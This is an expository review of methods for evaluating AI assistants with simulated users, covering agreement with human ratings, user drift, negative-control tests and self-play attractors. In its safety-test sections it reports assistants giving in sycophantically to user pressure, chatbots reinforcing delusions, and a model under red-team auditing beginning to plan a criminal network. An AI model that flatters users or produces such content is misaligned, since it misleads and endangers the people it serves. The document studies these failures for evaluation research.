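Both studies gave people only one agent to talk to, so neither shows whether the agent that does best in simulation also does best with people. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, on maths tutoring and document writing. They then had GPT-4o play the users and measured the rank correlation between the resulting ratings and the human ones, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for document writing. Giving the simulator a detailed profile of the user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of the human study.

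These correlations are encouraging, but they overstate how well a new study could rank the assistants it tests. Each correlation covers 27 points, one for each of the nine assistants at each of three difficulty levels or document types. If people and simulators both give low ratings on hard problems, the correlation rises even when they disagree about the assistants. Dou and colleagues also extracted each profile from the same conversation the simulator had to imitate, and most new studies have no such conversations.

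Agreement can be much weaker on other tasks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain, most of whom were assigned one of three models to consult. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the full scenario, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%. When simulated patients replaced the participants, scores were higher and correlated only weakly with the human results. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed.

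Changing the simulator can change every score without changing the ranking. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants give in to users and whether they acknowledge users' feelings properly. They paired each of three assistants with each of three simulators. Each percentage below is the share of 100 scenarios in which the assistant failed to acknowledge the user's feelings properly.

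| Assistant | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as user | Gemma-4-26B as user | GPT-6-Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| GLM 5.3 | 10% | 12% | 31% |

GLM's 10% failure rate changes with the simulator, but GLM still fails least often. From the first column to the last, the three assistants' failure rates rise by 23, 25 and 21 points, so their order stays the same. Chen and colleagues also changed simulators and found that no target moved by more than four points and the strongest stayed first.

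Two invented targets illustrate how the ranking can flip when each talks to a user whose flattery stays constant. As in the earlier illustration of the loop, half of a target's current drift carries over to the next turn, and its bias and its imitation of the user add to that. Its drift then settles at 2 × (bias + imitation × user's flattery). Target A has a bias of 0.1 and imitates weakly, at 0.1, while Target B has a smaller bias of 0.02 but imitates strongly, at 0.4.

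| Target | People (flattery 0.1) | Simulator 1 (flattery 0.5) | Simulator 2 (flattery 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Both simulators make B look worse than A, but people would find A worse. The order changes at a flattery level of about 0.27, which is between the levels of the people and the simulators. Two simulators can therefore agree on the wrong order if they err in the same direction, as most of the general-purpose simulators did in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

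The ranking flips because A and B respond differently to the user. If both imitated the user equally strongly, a more flattering user would raise their scores by the same amount without changing their order. It is therefore worth checking how much each target's score changes when the simulator changes. If the scores change by different amounts, the ranking may flip with users outside the tested range, even if it has not flipped within that range.

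### Running the comparison

1. Fix the target's version and system prompt, the tasks, the number of turns and the judge. Then repeat the runs with the same simulator to find out how much scores vary by chance. In three repeats by Pulipaka and colleagues, each assistant's sycophancy rate stayed within a range of 3 to 5 points.

2. Run every target with at least two simulators from different developers, using the same persona and instructions. Avoid simulators that are also targets, because one of the pairings is then self-play. Using several, as *The Assistant Axis* does with its auditor models, helps most when the study reports the results for each one.

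3. Have people complete a smaller set of the tasks with at least two targets, assigned at random. Zhou and colleagues recommend a set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. With success rates near 50%, about 50 conversations per target are enough to put a 20-point gap two standard errors from zero. A 5-point gap needs about 800, so it is sensible to start with targets that the simulators placed far apart.

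4. Compare the scores within each group of tasks, then the ranking of the targets, then the change over the turns. A match in final outcomes does not guarantee a match along the way. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people use Amazon's shopping assistant and had models imitate each of them. The imitations matched their originals well on whether to buy, but their paths through the conversation had little in common and only about 2% of pairs chose the same product. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) likewise argues that a simulator should reproduce when and how agents fail with real users, as well as how those users write.

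5. If the simulated conversations look unrealistic, find out which side is responsible. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) points out that an unrealistic assistant can spoil a conversation however good the simulated customer is. It therefore also gives the simulator a real conversation up to some turn and compares its next message with what the person actually wrote.

People vary a lot too. When two of Dou and colleagues' participants worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed in 78.5% of cases, and by more than one point out of ten in 41.9%. In the studies on τ-bench and on medical advice, participants acted out assigned scenarios. A person with a lost parcel or a real headache may behave differently, so even a human sample only approximates real use.

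### Safety tests that changed the user

Few safety tests have gone through all these steps. The sycophancy half of FIGS is one of the more reassuring cases. Failure rates varied little with the simulator that played the user, ranging from 38% to 42% for DeepSeek, 67% to 72% for Gemini and 57% to 64% for GLM. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the choice of simulator does not affect what this half measures.

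That conclusion is slightly too strong, because all three simulators followed the same written plan, which sets out the arguments or pressure available to the user in each of its five messages. The swap changed only the model carrying out the plan, so the plan itself may have produced the stability. In the other half of FIGS, DeepSeek failed 28 scenarios with GPT-6-Astra that it passed with the default simulator. In those scenarios, Astra added to the plan by raising the personal stakes and returning to painful feelings across several turns. No people took part, so the study cannot show which simulator was closer to a real user.

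Kirk and colleagues included both real people and GPT-4o's imitations of them, and found more sycophancy with the imitations. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) adds that they found similar slopes for the two groups, which suggests that the simulation's error was more in the level of sycophancy than in the trend.

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used simulated users to measure how often models behave like humans, for instance by expressing empathy. They then had 1,101 people converse with a model and found that these behaviours predicted how human-like the model seemed. This supports their choice of behaviours, but doesn't show that models behave that way equally often with people.

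There is less evidence on delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that none of the earlier tests it reviews used data from real users. Those tests examined whether chatbots reinforce false beliefs, and several found that many or all models did.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) instead asked experts to choose the simulator. ImpactBench covers effects on users' wellbeing, learning and relationships. Five experts, who did not know which model was which, rated the realism of six candidate models across ten scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 came first and played the user in all 48,540 of the benchmark's conversations.

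Choosing the simulated user by blind ratings is better than choosing it by habit, but it doesn't test whether the results would hold with a different simulated user. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and is also one of the ten targets, so it is the only target that converses with itself. The runner-up, Grok 4.3, was not a target, although a newer Grok was. Rerunning a few hundred conversations with Grok 4.3 as the user would show whether Claude Sonnet 5's rank depends on conversing with itself.

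Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested parts of the simulator's instructions. The share of failures rose from 35.9% to 39.8% when the simulator was told to press for a failure, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the instruction may have had no effect or a large one.

### Realistic users can cause drift too

If a simulator passes every comparison with people, the drift it produces will probably occur with people as well, but it may still come from the user's side. In the earlier illustration, an unbiased target drifted to 0.44 because its partner was biased. If real users have the same bias and react in the same way, they will also bring the target to 0.44. The simulated and human results will then match, even though the target has no tendency to drift on its own.

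In FIGS, only 6% of the sycophancy failures that the judge quoted under the standard prompt were in the assistant's first reply, and 31% were in the fifth. Many of the plans have the user push back or repeat a request as the conversation goes on, so the assistant faces pressure in later replies that it did not face in the first. The increase is therefore not clear evidence that the model gradually gives way, and a human who followed such a plan could produce the same pattern.

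Experts who reviewed a sample of ImpactBench conversations found the simulated user realistic in 81.4% of them and judged that it put significant or extreme pressure on the target in 70.9%. These ratings are compatible because real people can be persistent. To separate the target's own disposition from the effect of that pressure, a study has to keep the user's messages the same whatever the target writes.

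## Checking whether the simulated user changes with the model it meets

Even if a simulated user behaves realistically in every conversation, it can spoil a comparison between two targets by acting like a different person with each, as the simulated man did with the two health coaches. Lin and colleagues call this change user drift.

A persona such as "30-year-old man" leaves nearly everything unspecified, including his fitness, income and politics. The model playing him can infer these details from the other model's messages. If a health coach asks about heart-rate zones, for example, it can infer that the man probably trains. Such inferences keep an ordinary conversation coherent, but in an experiment they let the coach's questions change the man's background, which would already be fixed if he were real.

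Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found the problem in a simpler setting. They had GPT-4o-mini play a grocery shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal level. When a product's price was higher, the simulated shopper also gave higher figures for the price it last paid, the price of a rival brand and the number of days until the product expired. Simulated demand rose until prices reached a middling level and then fell, whereas demand among 991 people who answered the same questions fell throughout as the price rose.

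### Two formulas and a worked example

Let L be the stated persona, X everything about the person, A the agent the person meets and Y the outcome, such as a satisfaction rating. In a randomised experiment with people, the average outcome with agent a is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | L) dX

The integral takes the average rating from each kind of person and weights it by how common that kind of person is. In the simulated experiment, the average is

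E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] × P(X | A = a, L) dX

The only change is the extra "A = a" in the last factor. The mix of people now depends on the agent, so the two agents face different populations.

Lin and colleagues trace this to the texts that models learn from. Serious athletes seek out technical advice, so the two appear together in those texts. Athletes may also be harder to please. A trait associated with both the treatment and the outcome is a confounder, and it can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. A real trial breaks the link between the trait and the treatment by assigning coaches at random. In a simulation, the researcher also assigns the coach, but the model then gives the simulated man traits that fit that coach.

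An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that half of all 30-year-old men are athletes, but that 80% of the simulated men become athletes when they talk to the technical coach and only 20% do when they talk to the general coach.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by athletes | 5 | 5 |
| Rating by inactive men | 7 | 7 |
| Average in a real trial | 6.0 | 6.0 |
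| Average in the simulation | 5.4 | 6.6 |

The coaches are equally good, but the general coach scores 1.2 points higher in the simulation. If the technical coach were really one point better for everybody, it would still score 0.2 points lower. Lin and colleagues express this as true effect = observed effect − selection bias, which here is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0. Drift can therefore create, hide or reverse a difference between two targets. The formula can't be used to correct a real study, because nobody knows the selection bias.

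### Which changes are faults

People also behave differently with different models, so a change in the simulated user's messages is not in itself an error. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a routine email and, if the reply is excellent, then asks for help with a sensitive one. In the paper's invented figures, the better model succeeds in 81.1% of cases and the weaker one in 86.7%, because users bring harder requests to the better model. A good simulated user should also make harder requests after excellent replies.

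A simulated user's ambitions may therefore change with the model, but the user's race or past voting record should not. Lin and colleagues base their test on traits that should not change, which they call negative control outcomes. The term comes from epidemiology. A vaccine does not protect bones, so if vaccinated people broke fewer bones, a researcher would suspect that they had been healthier or more careful from the start.

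*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a valid control. The treatment must not affect it, and it must share the sources of bias that threaten the main outcome. In the coaching study, the question "Did you play a sport at school?" meets both conditions. Citizenship meets the first but probably fails the second, because athletes and inactive men are equally likely to be citizens.

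### The test step by step

1. Write one persona and use it, word for word, with both agents.

2. Choose several control questions with fixed answer options, and decide in advance how large a difference would count as drift.

3. Run the same persona many times with each agent.

4. After each conversation, make a separate copy of the transcript for every question. The simulated user then sees the conversation and one question, so its answer about politics cannot influence its answer about race or its rating of the agent.

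5. For each persona and question, compute the total variation distance between the two sets of answers. This is half the sum of the differences in share, ignoring their signs:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer | agent 1) − P(answer | agent 0)|

A distance of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means that the two sets have no answer in common.

6. Compare the result with the distance that chance alone produces.

Suppose one persona answers a question about political party 30 times with each agent.

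| Answer | With agent 0 | With agent 1 | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 6 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Democrat | 15 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Independent | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and the distance is half that, 0.30. If all 60 answers came from the same mix regardless of agent, the distance between two groups of 30 would still average about 0.15, and it would be 0.30 or more about one time in twenty. For n answers per agent, the average chance distance is roughly the sum over options of √(p(1 − p)/(πn)), where p is the option's share. With only five answers per agent, that average is about 0.35, so an observed distance of 0.30 would not be evidence that the agent made a difference.

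Adding personas does not lower this floor. Without any drift, the average over 100 such personas would still be about 0.15, although it would be precise enough for an average of 0.20 to be strong evidence of drift. More runs per persona do lower the floor, and quadrupling the runs halves it. More answer options tend to raise it. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) proves that, in the worst case, the squared error of this kind of estimate is at least on the order of the number of options divided by the sample size. The easiest way to find the floor is to run two batches with the same agent and measure the distance between them.

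### Adding traits to the persona

If the distance is too large, Lin and colleagues make the persona more specific, which leaves the model less to infer. They ask the simulated user about a further trait, such as religion, after it talks with each agent. With 30 runs for each of the two agents, this gives 60 answers. They pick one at random, add it to the persona and start again with both agents, without the old conversations. They repeat this until the average distance falls below the chosen threshold or the budget runs out.

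Drawing from both agents' answers keeps the procedure from writing the drift into the persona, as it would if each version of the user kept its own answer. Lin and colleagues add traits in small batches because long prompts cost more and can degrade a model's performance, and because every added trait narrows the range of people the persona can represent.

Tests of the procedure used six models as simulated users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, the small Gemma-3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash. Most experiments used 100 personas, each specifying only an age and a sex, with 30 trials per persona. Those with Gemini used 10 personas, with five trials each.

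In the survey setting, the simulated user read a statement arguing that border security should be a high or a low priority, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. The controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and the priority of five other issues, such as climate change. In the book and film settings, the user talked for several turns with a Gemma-4-31B recommender instructed to discuss one title favourably or unfavourably. The user then rated how likely it was to read or watch the title. The controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and whether the user had already heard of the title.

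In all three settings, traits were added two at a time, starting with region, income, education, marital status, religion and religious attendance. Then came twenty questions written for that setting, such as which cable news network the person watches or how many books they read in a year.

### Where the remedy worked

Lin and colleagues found substantial distances across models and settings before any additions. The distance fell over the rounds in the survey. It fell clearly in the book setting for Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemini, and in the film setting for Gemma-4-31B and both versions of Qwen3. The measured effect of the statement or recommender also shifted in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests drift had distorted the first estimates.

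In the survey, the distance for several models, including Gemma-3 and Qwen3, rose as the researchers added generic demographics (region, income, education and marital status). It began to fall when they added religion, and fell further with the questions about immigration and politics. This raises a concern about the common practice of describing simulated users by demographics alone.

GPT-OSS-20B's distance changed little or not at all with longer personas in the book and film settings. It may have had little drift to remove, and in the film setting its distance was small from the start. But it was also among the worst models at recalling its own persona after the conversation, and in some settings it often refused to answer the control questions. Longer personas may therefore have had little effect because the model wasn't following its persona.

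Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. The film results fit this explanation, since the two smallest and oldest models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, drifted least. But in the survey results, Gemma-3-4B drifted far more than the other models, which does not fit.

The falling curves may also overstate the improvement. Lin and colleagues warn that chance inflates the distance, but they plot it without subtracting the chance level, which falls when a persona's answers become more consistent. Suppose extra traits change a persona's answers about party from an even three-way split to 90%, 5% and 5% with both agents. With 30 runs per agent, the chance level drops from about 0.15 to about 0.07, even though there was no drift to remove. The problem is worst for Gemini, which has five trials per persona. Measuring the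 chance level again in every round would show how much of the fall comes from reduced drift.

### When adding traits does harm

Some of the added traits could be changed by the treatment in a real person. After reading a statement about border security, the simulated respondent answers "Do you believe the US borders are currently secure?" The statement might work by changing a real reader's mind about this. Fixing the answer in the persona removes part of the real effect along with the bias. The same problem affects the question about the user's mood today, which comes after a conversation with a gloomy or an enthusiastic recommender. Traits settled before the conversation, such as past habits, are safer to fix.

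*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same rule by studying simulators trained on old conversations that were labelled afterwards, with labels such as "frustrated user". If a poor agent caused the frustration, the simulated user will stay frustrated even with an excellent one. In the paper's example, an old agent recommended a good item half the time and a bad one half the time, and half its users bought something. A new agent that always recommends the good item would sell to 80% of real users, but the simulated figure stays at 50% because the simulated users don't react to the better recommendations. The paper recommends giving the simulator traits that exist before the conversation, such as low patience, and letting the conversation determine whether the user becomes frustrated.

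Extra detail can also make a simulated person unnatural. Gui and Toubia told the model a rival brand's price so that it wouldn't guess one. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and otherwise refused, whereas real shoppers are less attentive. In another test, Gui and Toubia added traits step by step and compared the predicted purchases with those of real people.

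| Traits in the persona | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic traits | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 traits | 0.141 |
| 25 traits | 0.203 |
| 30 traits | 0.193 |

Adding one relevant trait more than halved the error, but most of the traits added later raised it again. The drift test would not have revealed this, because a simulated user can be equally unnatural with both agents. This result also makes it harder to infer earlier bias from a shift in the effect estimate, since the estimate may shift because the model gives too much weight to the new traits. Distinguishing these two explanations requires a comparison with people.

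Gui and Toubia prefer a different remedy, telling the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this. It reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. However, the new prompt also has the model predict the customer's choice instead of playing the customer, so some of the gain may come from the change of task. Gui and Toubia tested single purchase decisions, and it is unclear how well a simulated user could converse naturally if told that its partner is an experimental treatment.

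### What a small distance leaves open

A small distance is weak evidence that the simulated user stayed the same if the controls are insensitive to the change. In the coaching example, the share of athletes differs by 0.60 between the two simulated groups. If 90% of athletes and 30% of inactive men played a sport at school, the groups' answers about school sport would differ by 0.36. If the figures were 60% and 50%, the answers would differ by only 0.06, less than chance produces in 30 runs. The bias in the satisfaction ratings would be 1.2 points in both cases. In Lin and colleagues' book setting, the demographic controls hardly changed for some models, even where the estimated effect was still changing.

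Refusals also hide drift. Lin and colleagues record an answer that matches none of the options as "Unknown". If 25 of 30 answers are "Unknown" with both agents, the distance cannot exceed 0.17, even if every remaining answer changes. A study should therefore report how often the simulated user refused with each agent.

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that opposing biases can cancel. If one agent makes the simulated user both richer and better educated, the two changes may shift its choice of party in opposite directions and leave its answers about party unchanged, while both still affect what it likes to read. They also stress that no finite sample can prove that a control is unaffected, and that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the outcome.

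The test can also give false alarms. One of the survey's controls is the priority a person gives to terrorism, and a statement about national security might lead real people to raise it. A shift in that control may therefore be an ordinary reaction to the statement, though a shift in race or citizenship can't be explained that way.

Even a persona that passes this check may no longer represent the intended population. In the survey, Gemma-4-31B's overall mix of answers to some controls changed as the researchers added traits. Both agents then met similar people, but these differed from the people the study set out to simulate.

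### Follow-up work

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the remedy most directly in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They changed one trait in a persona, such as a user's appetite for risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice changed too, such as which colour of phone case the user would take. In five open-weight models, they read the answer probabilities directly, which removes sampling noise. They counted a case as unstable if the distance between the probabilities before and after the change exceeded 0.15.

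At most 3.6% of cases were unstable when the persona stated a colour preference, compared with between 37.7% and 76.3% when it stated that the user had no preference. A persona can therefore keep a definite trait stable much more reliably than it can keep indifference stable, which is a problem for simulating the many people who have no strong view. But in some models, stating a preference weakened the response to the trait that the researchers wanted to study.

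Ren and colleagues also found that a model can answer questions about its persona correctly without behaving stably. In 515 of 800 evaluations, the model reported the neutral preference correctly at least 90% of the time, yet its choices shifted with the other trait. Most of Lin and colleagues' controls are such self-reports. The experiments differ, since Ren and colleagues changed a line of the persona and Lin and colleagues changed the treatment the user met. Still, a sensible addition would be a few controls in which the simulated user chooses between options unrelated to the agent.

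There is also evidence that models can predict experimental results well. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (Nakajima, 2026) cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who gave models descriptions of 70 survey experiments. The models' predictions correlated strongly with 469 measured effects but were systematically too large. In that task, the model reads about a study and forecasts its result, much as in Gui and Toubia's revised prompt. A simulated user has to act as a participant, so success at forecasting does not show that the simulated user stays the same person.

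Extra traits may also weaken as a conversation gets longer, as the personas in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* did despite reminders. In ten-turn dialogues, Ren and colleagues tried an instruction that limited the trait's scope and supplied a default preference. It reduced unwanted shifts in all eight models tested, but only three stayed within the tolerance at every turn measured while still responding properly to the intended trait. A study of long conversations should therefore ask the control questions at several points, or script the user's messages in advance so that the user cannot change.

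## Changing the partner: same-model and mixed pairings

A study can keep the target model fixed and change its partner. If the drift stays the same with every partner, it probably comes from the target, but if it appears only with some partners, it depends at least partly on the pairing. Most studies start with self-play, and many don't test any other pairing.

### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

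The best-known self-play result comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or messages made of blank space. Anthropic called this ending the "spiritual bliss" attractor. In 200 such conversations, "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

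These instances had no way to end the conversation. When Anthropic gave them one, they stopped after about seven turns, typically after they had discussed philosophy and thanked each other but before any bliss. Being forced to continue was therefore part of what caused the bliss.

Claude also reached the same state without an open-ended prompt, in about 13% of conversations within 50 turns, when Anthropic's automated safety tests gave it a specific task or role. In one of these conversations, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate. This shows that the ending can survive a change in the partner's role. It may not show that the ending can survive a change of model, because the auditor may also have been Claude with different instructions, as it was in another test in the same card.

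Ko and Geiping credit the usual explanation, that the instances amplify each other's small biases, to a June 2025 essay by Scott Alexander. If each message is 10% warmer than the last, warmth grows 17-fold over 30 messages. If each is 3% warmer, it grows only 2.4-fold, and if each is 3% cooler, it falls to 0.4 of its starting level. Two models that start out equally warm can therefore end in very different places because they differ slightly in how strongly they return warmth. Self-play cannot show whether Opus 4 has an unusual leaning towards mysticism or an ordinary one that it amplifies unusually strongly.

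The explanation does not apply to everything models express. When Ko and Geiping had copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, the copies' stated opinions settled at a level typical of that model rather than becoming more and more extreme.

### Where later models end up

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a new round of open-ended conversations between copies of the same model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web summary of that part of the card, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models.

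| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Bliss, with capitals, infinity signs and celebratory emojis | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Single emojis | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Single emojis | 57% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Single emojis | about 65% |
| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

According to the summary, the bliss ending no longer appears from version 4.5 onwards. The Mythos Preview ending may be another effect of forced continuation, because the two instances discuss the pressure to end the conversation and being unable to end it.

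Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, found the bliss ending in other companies' models as well as Anthropic's. They had pairs of copies of the same model exchange 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that invited them to explore whatever "calls to" them. Four of the seven models reached bliss before the halfway point and stayed there: Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly didn't reach it. One pair of Groks spent its late turns on successive motions in a lawsuit about a flood.

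In experiments by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, both the model and the opening affected whether dialogues reached bliss. Three of the seven models mostly stayed out of bliss under the same prompt. All five DeepSeek dialogues that began with the usual greeting ended in bliss, but none of the three that began with an arithmetic problem did. These results count against the researchers' interpretation. They suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, and not a particular model or prompt, because models reached it from different starting points.

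They also found that models answered harmful requests more safely after these dialogues, especially those that ended in bliss. They acknowledge that the bliss dialogues came mostly from different models than the rest, so the effect of the ending is hard to separate from the effect of the model. Mixed pairs could help separate the two. If GPT-4.1 nano reached bliss when talking to Gemini, a researcher could compare its answers after that dialogue with its answers after an ordinary one.

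An informal survey from early 2026 tested whether models could be steered away from their usual endings. Pairs of GPT-5.2 tended to design elaborate systems. When asked to talk about climbing, they began normally but ended in a loop of technical rules. When a system prompt forbade this kind of design work, they still returned to a branching decision scheme by turn 22. The survey also paired Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok. The two invented a colour, wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a ritual. Sonnet then wrote that they were probably stuck, but the conversation still dwindled towards silence. So a different partner doesn't always prevent a ritual ending, though this was only one pairing.

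The same survey included self-play with Olmo, a model whose developers publish saved versions, or checkpoints, from different stages of training. At a checkpoint partway through training on example replies, the copies sent the same paragraphs back and forth from every starting prompt. After a further stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, the conversations became varied. Late in the final stage, reinforcement learning, four of five conversations turned calm and meditative, while the finished models had no single typical ending. Training clearly changes how self-play ends, but each checkpoint talked to itself, so the target and the partner changed together. Pairing every checkpoint with one fixed checkpoint would show how much of the change came from the target.

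### Why the reported shares differ

Published figures for Claude Opus 4 range from about 13% to 100%, because they count different things.

| What counts | Share |
|---|---|
| The word "consciousness" appears | 100% |
| The instances discuss consciousness or their own existence | 90–100% |
| The conversation reaches cosmic unity or similar themes by turn 30 | "most" |
| The praying-hands emoji appears | 42.5% |
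| Consciousness is the main topic (in the later test) | about 35% |
| A conversation with a set task reaches bliss within 50 turns | about 13% |

Retellings tend to apply the card's highest figure to the strongest claim. *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, a forum post, reports that about 100% of open-ended conversations reach bliss, but the card gives that figure for philosophical discussion. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish about the test, Fish, who set up the experiments, similarly recalls that practically all the conversations ended in something like bliss.

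Different definitions may also explain why Lopez-Sola and colleagues found bliss in Sonnet 4.5, although the ending supposedly disappeared with that generation. In its later test of seven models, Anthropic looked for capitals and celebratory emojis, and it did not include Sonnet 4.5. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model assign each dialogue to one of six phases and counted the last two, meditative language and messages reduced to symbols, as bliss. One Sonnet 4.5 dialogue ended with lines about peaceful silence, which fits their definition but not Anthropic's.

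To exclude ordinary farewells, they also counted a dialogue reduced to symbols as bliss only if it had first spent a sustained period in the gratitude phase or beyond. Haiku 4.5's emoji endings may not have met this condition. A study that reports an attractor should therefore publish its counting rule and preferably apply it to other researchers' transcripts.

### Measuring how far a partner moves a model

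Ko and Geiping tested the effect of a new partner far more systematically, using the 20-turn debates on 20 topics described earlier. The mixed debates used seven models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each was paired with every other model except GPT-4.1 nano, which was paired only with GPT-4o mini.

Ko and Geiping used a sentence encoder to turn each message into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for messages with similar meanings. They subtracted the average for each topic and treated the result as the message's position in space. A model's endpoint is the position of its last message. In self-play, the models' paths started close together and then separated. The paths also separated when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates had endpoints in comparable regions when run with three different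 random seeds.

Let s_A and s_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on one topic, and m_A and m_B their endpoints when they debate each other. Four measures describe what happened:

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

off-axis drift of A = |(m_A − s_A) − (pull on A) × (s_B − s_A)| / |s_B − s_A|

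The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, and the bars mean length. The pull is the fraction of the way A has moved towards B's self-play endpoint. Off-axis drift is A's sideways movement, in units of the distance between the two self-play endpoints.

Suppose positions lie on a single line, and in self-play A ends at 0 and B at 10. When they debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 6. The pull on A is 3/10 = 0.3, and the pull on B is 4/10 = 0.4. The gap shrinks from 10 to 3, so contraction is 70%, the sum of the two pulls. A's dominance over B is the difference between the pulls, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

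If A also moves 8 units sideways, its pull is still 0.3, but its off-axis drift is 0.8. The distance between the models is then √(3² + 8²) ≈ 8.5, and contraction falls to 15%.

The real debates look much more like the second case.

| Model | Pull | Off-axis drift | Spread of self-play endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.384 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.375 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.072 |
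| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.143 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.138 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.300 |

The last column gives the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their centre, across topics. The pull averages about 0.46 per model across all pairings. If both models moved along a single line, two pulls of that size would close 91% of the gap, but the average contraction was only 23.6%. Contraction ranged from 68.0% for the two GPT models to −1.3% for Grok and Gemini.

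Claude Haiku had the lowest pull and the greatest dominance. Its dominance was 0.538 over Nemotron, 0.507 over GPT-4o mini and 0.484 over Gemini. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.042, and the 95% interval included zero. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku is a strong attractor and that GPT-4.1 nano is especially malleable.

One piece of their evidence for model-specific regions does not support the claim. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the first model's own spread, and point out that every model scores above 1. No model could score below 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points includes the spread of each set. Even two models with identical centres and equal spreads would score 2.

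A better calculation still supports the conclusion. Subtracting both spreads leaves the squared distance between the centres. For Grok and Gemini this is about 0.10, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance with 20 topics, so the centres differ even though the regions around them are wide.

### Noise alone produces a pull

A more serious problem with the pull is that the self-play endpoint s_A appears in both parts of the numerator and in the denominator. If one self-play debate happens to end in an unusual place, the next debate will probably end closer to A's centre, and the formula can count this as movement towards B.

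To see how much, suppose that B has no influence on A at all. A's debates end at a centre a plus a random deviation, which is e in self-play and f in the mixed debate. B's self-play debate ends at b + g. The numerator of the pull is then

(f − e) · (b − a + g − e)

The deviations are independent and average zero, so every product averages out except e · e. Its average is V_A, A's variance between runs. The denominator averages |b − a|² + V_A + V_B, so

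pull without any influence ≈ V_A / (|b − a|² + V_A + V_B)

If both models have variance V and the squared distance between their centres is 2V, this is V/(4V) = 0.25. The approximation is good when the deviations are spread over many of the 384 directions, because the denominator then varies little from run to run.

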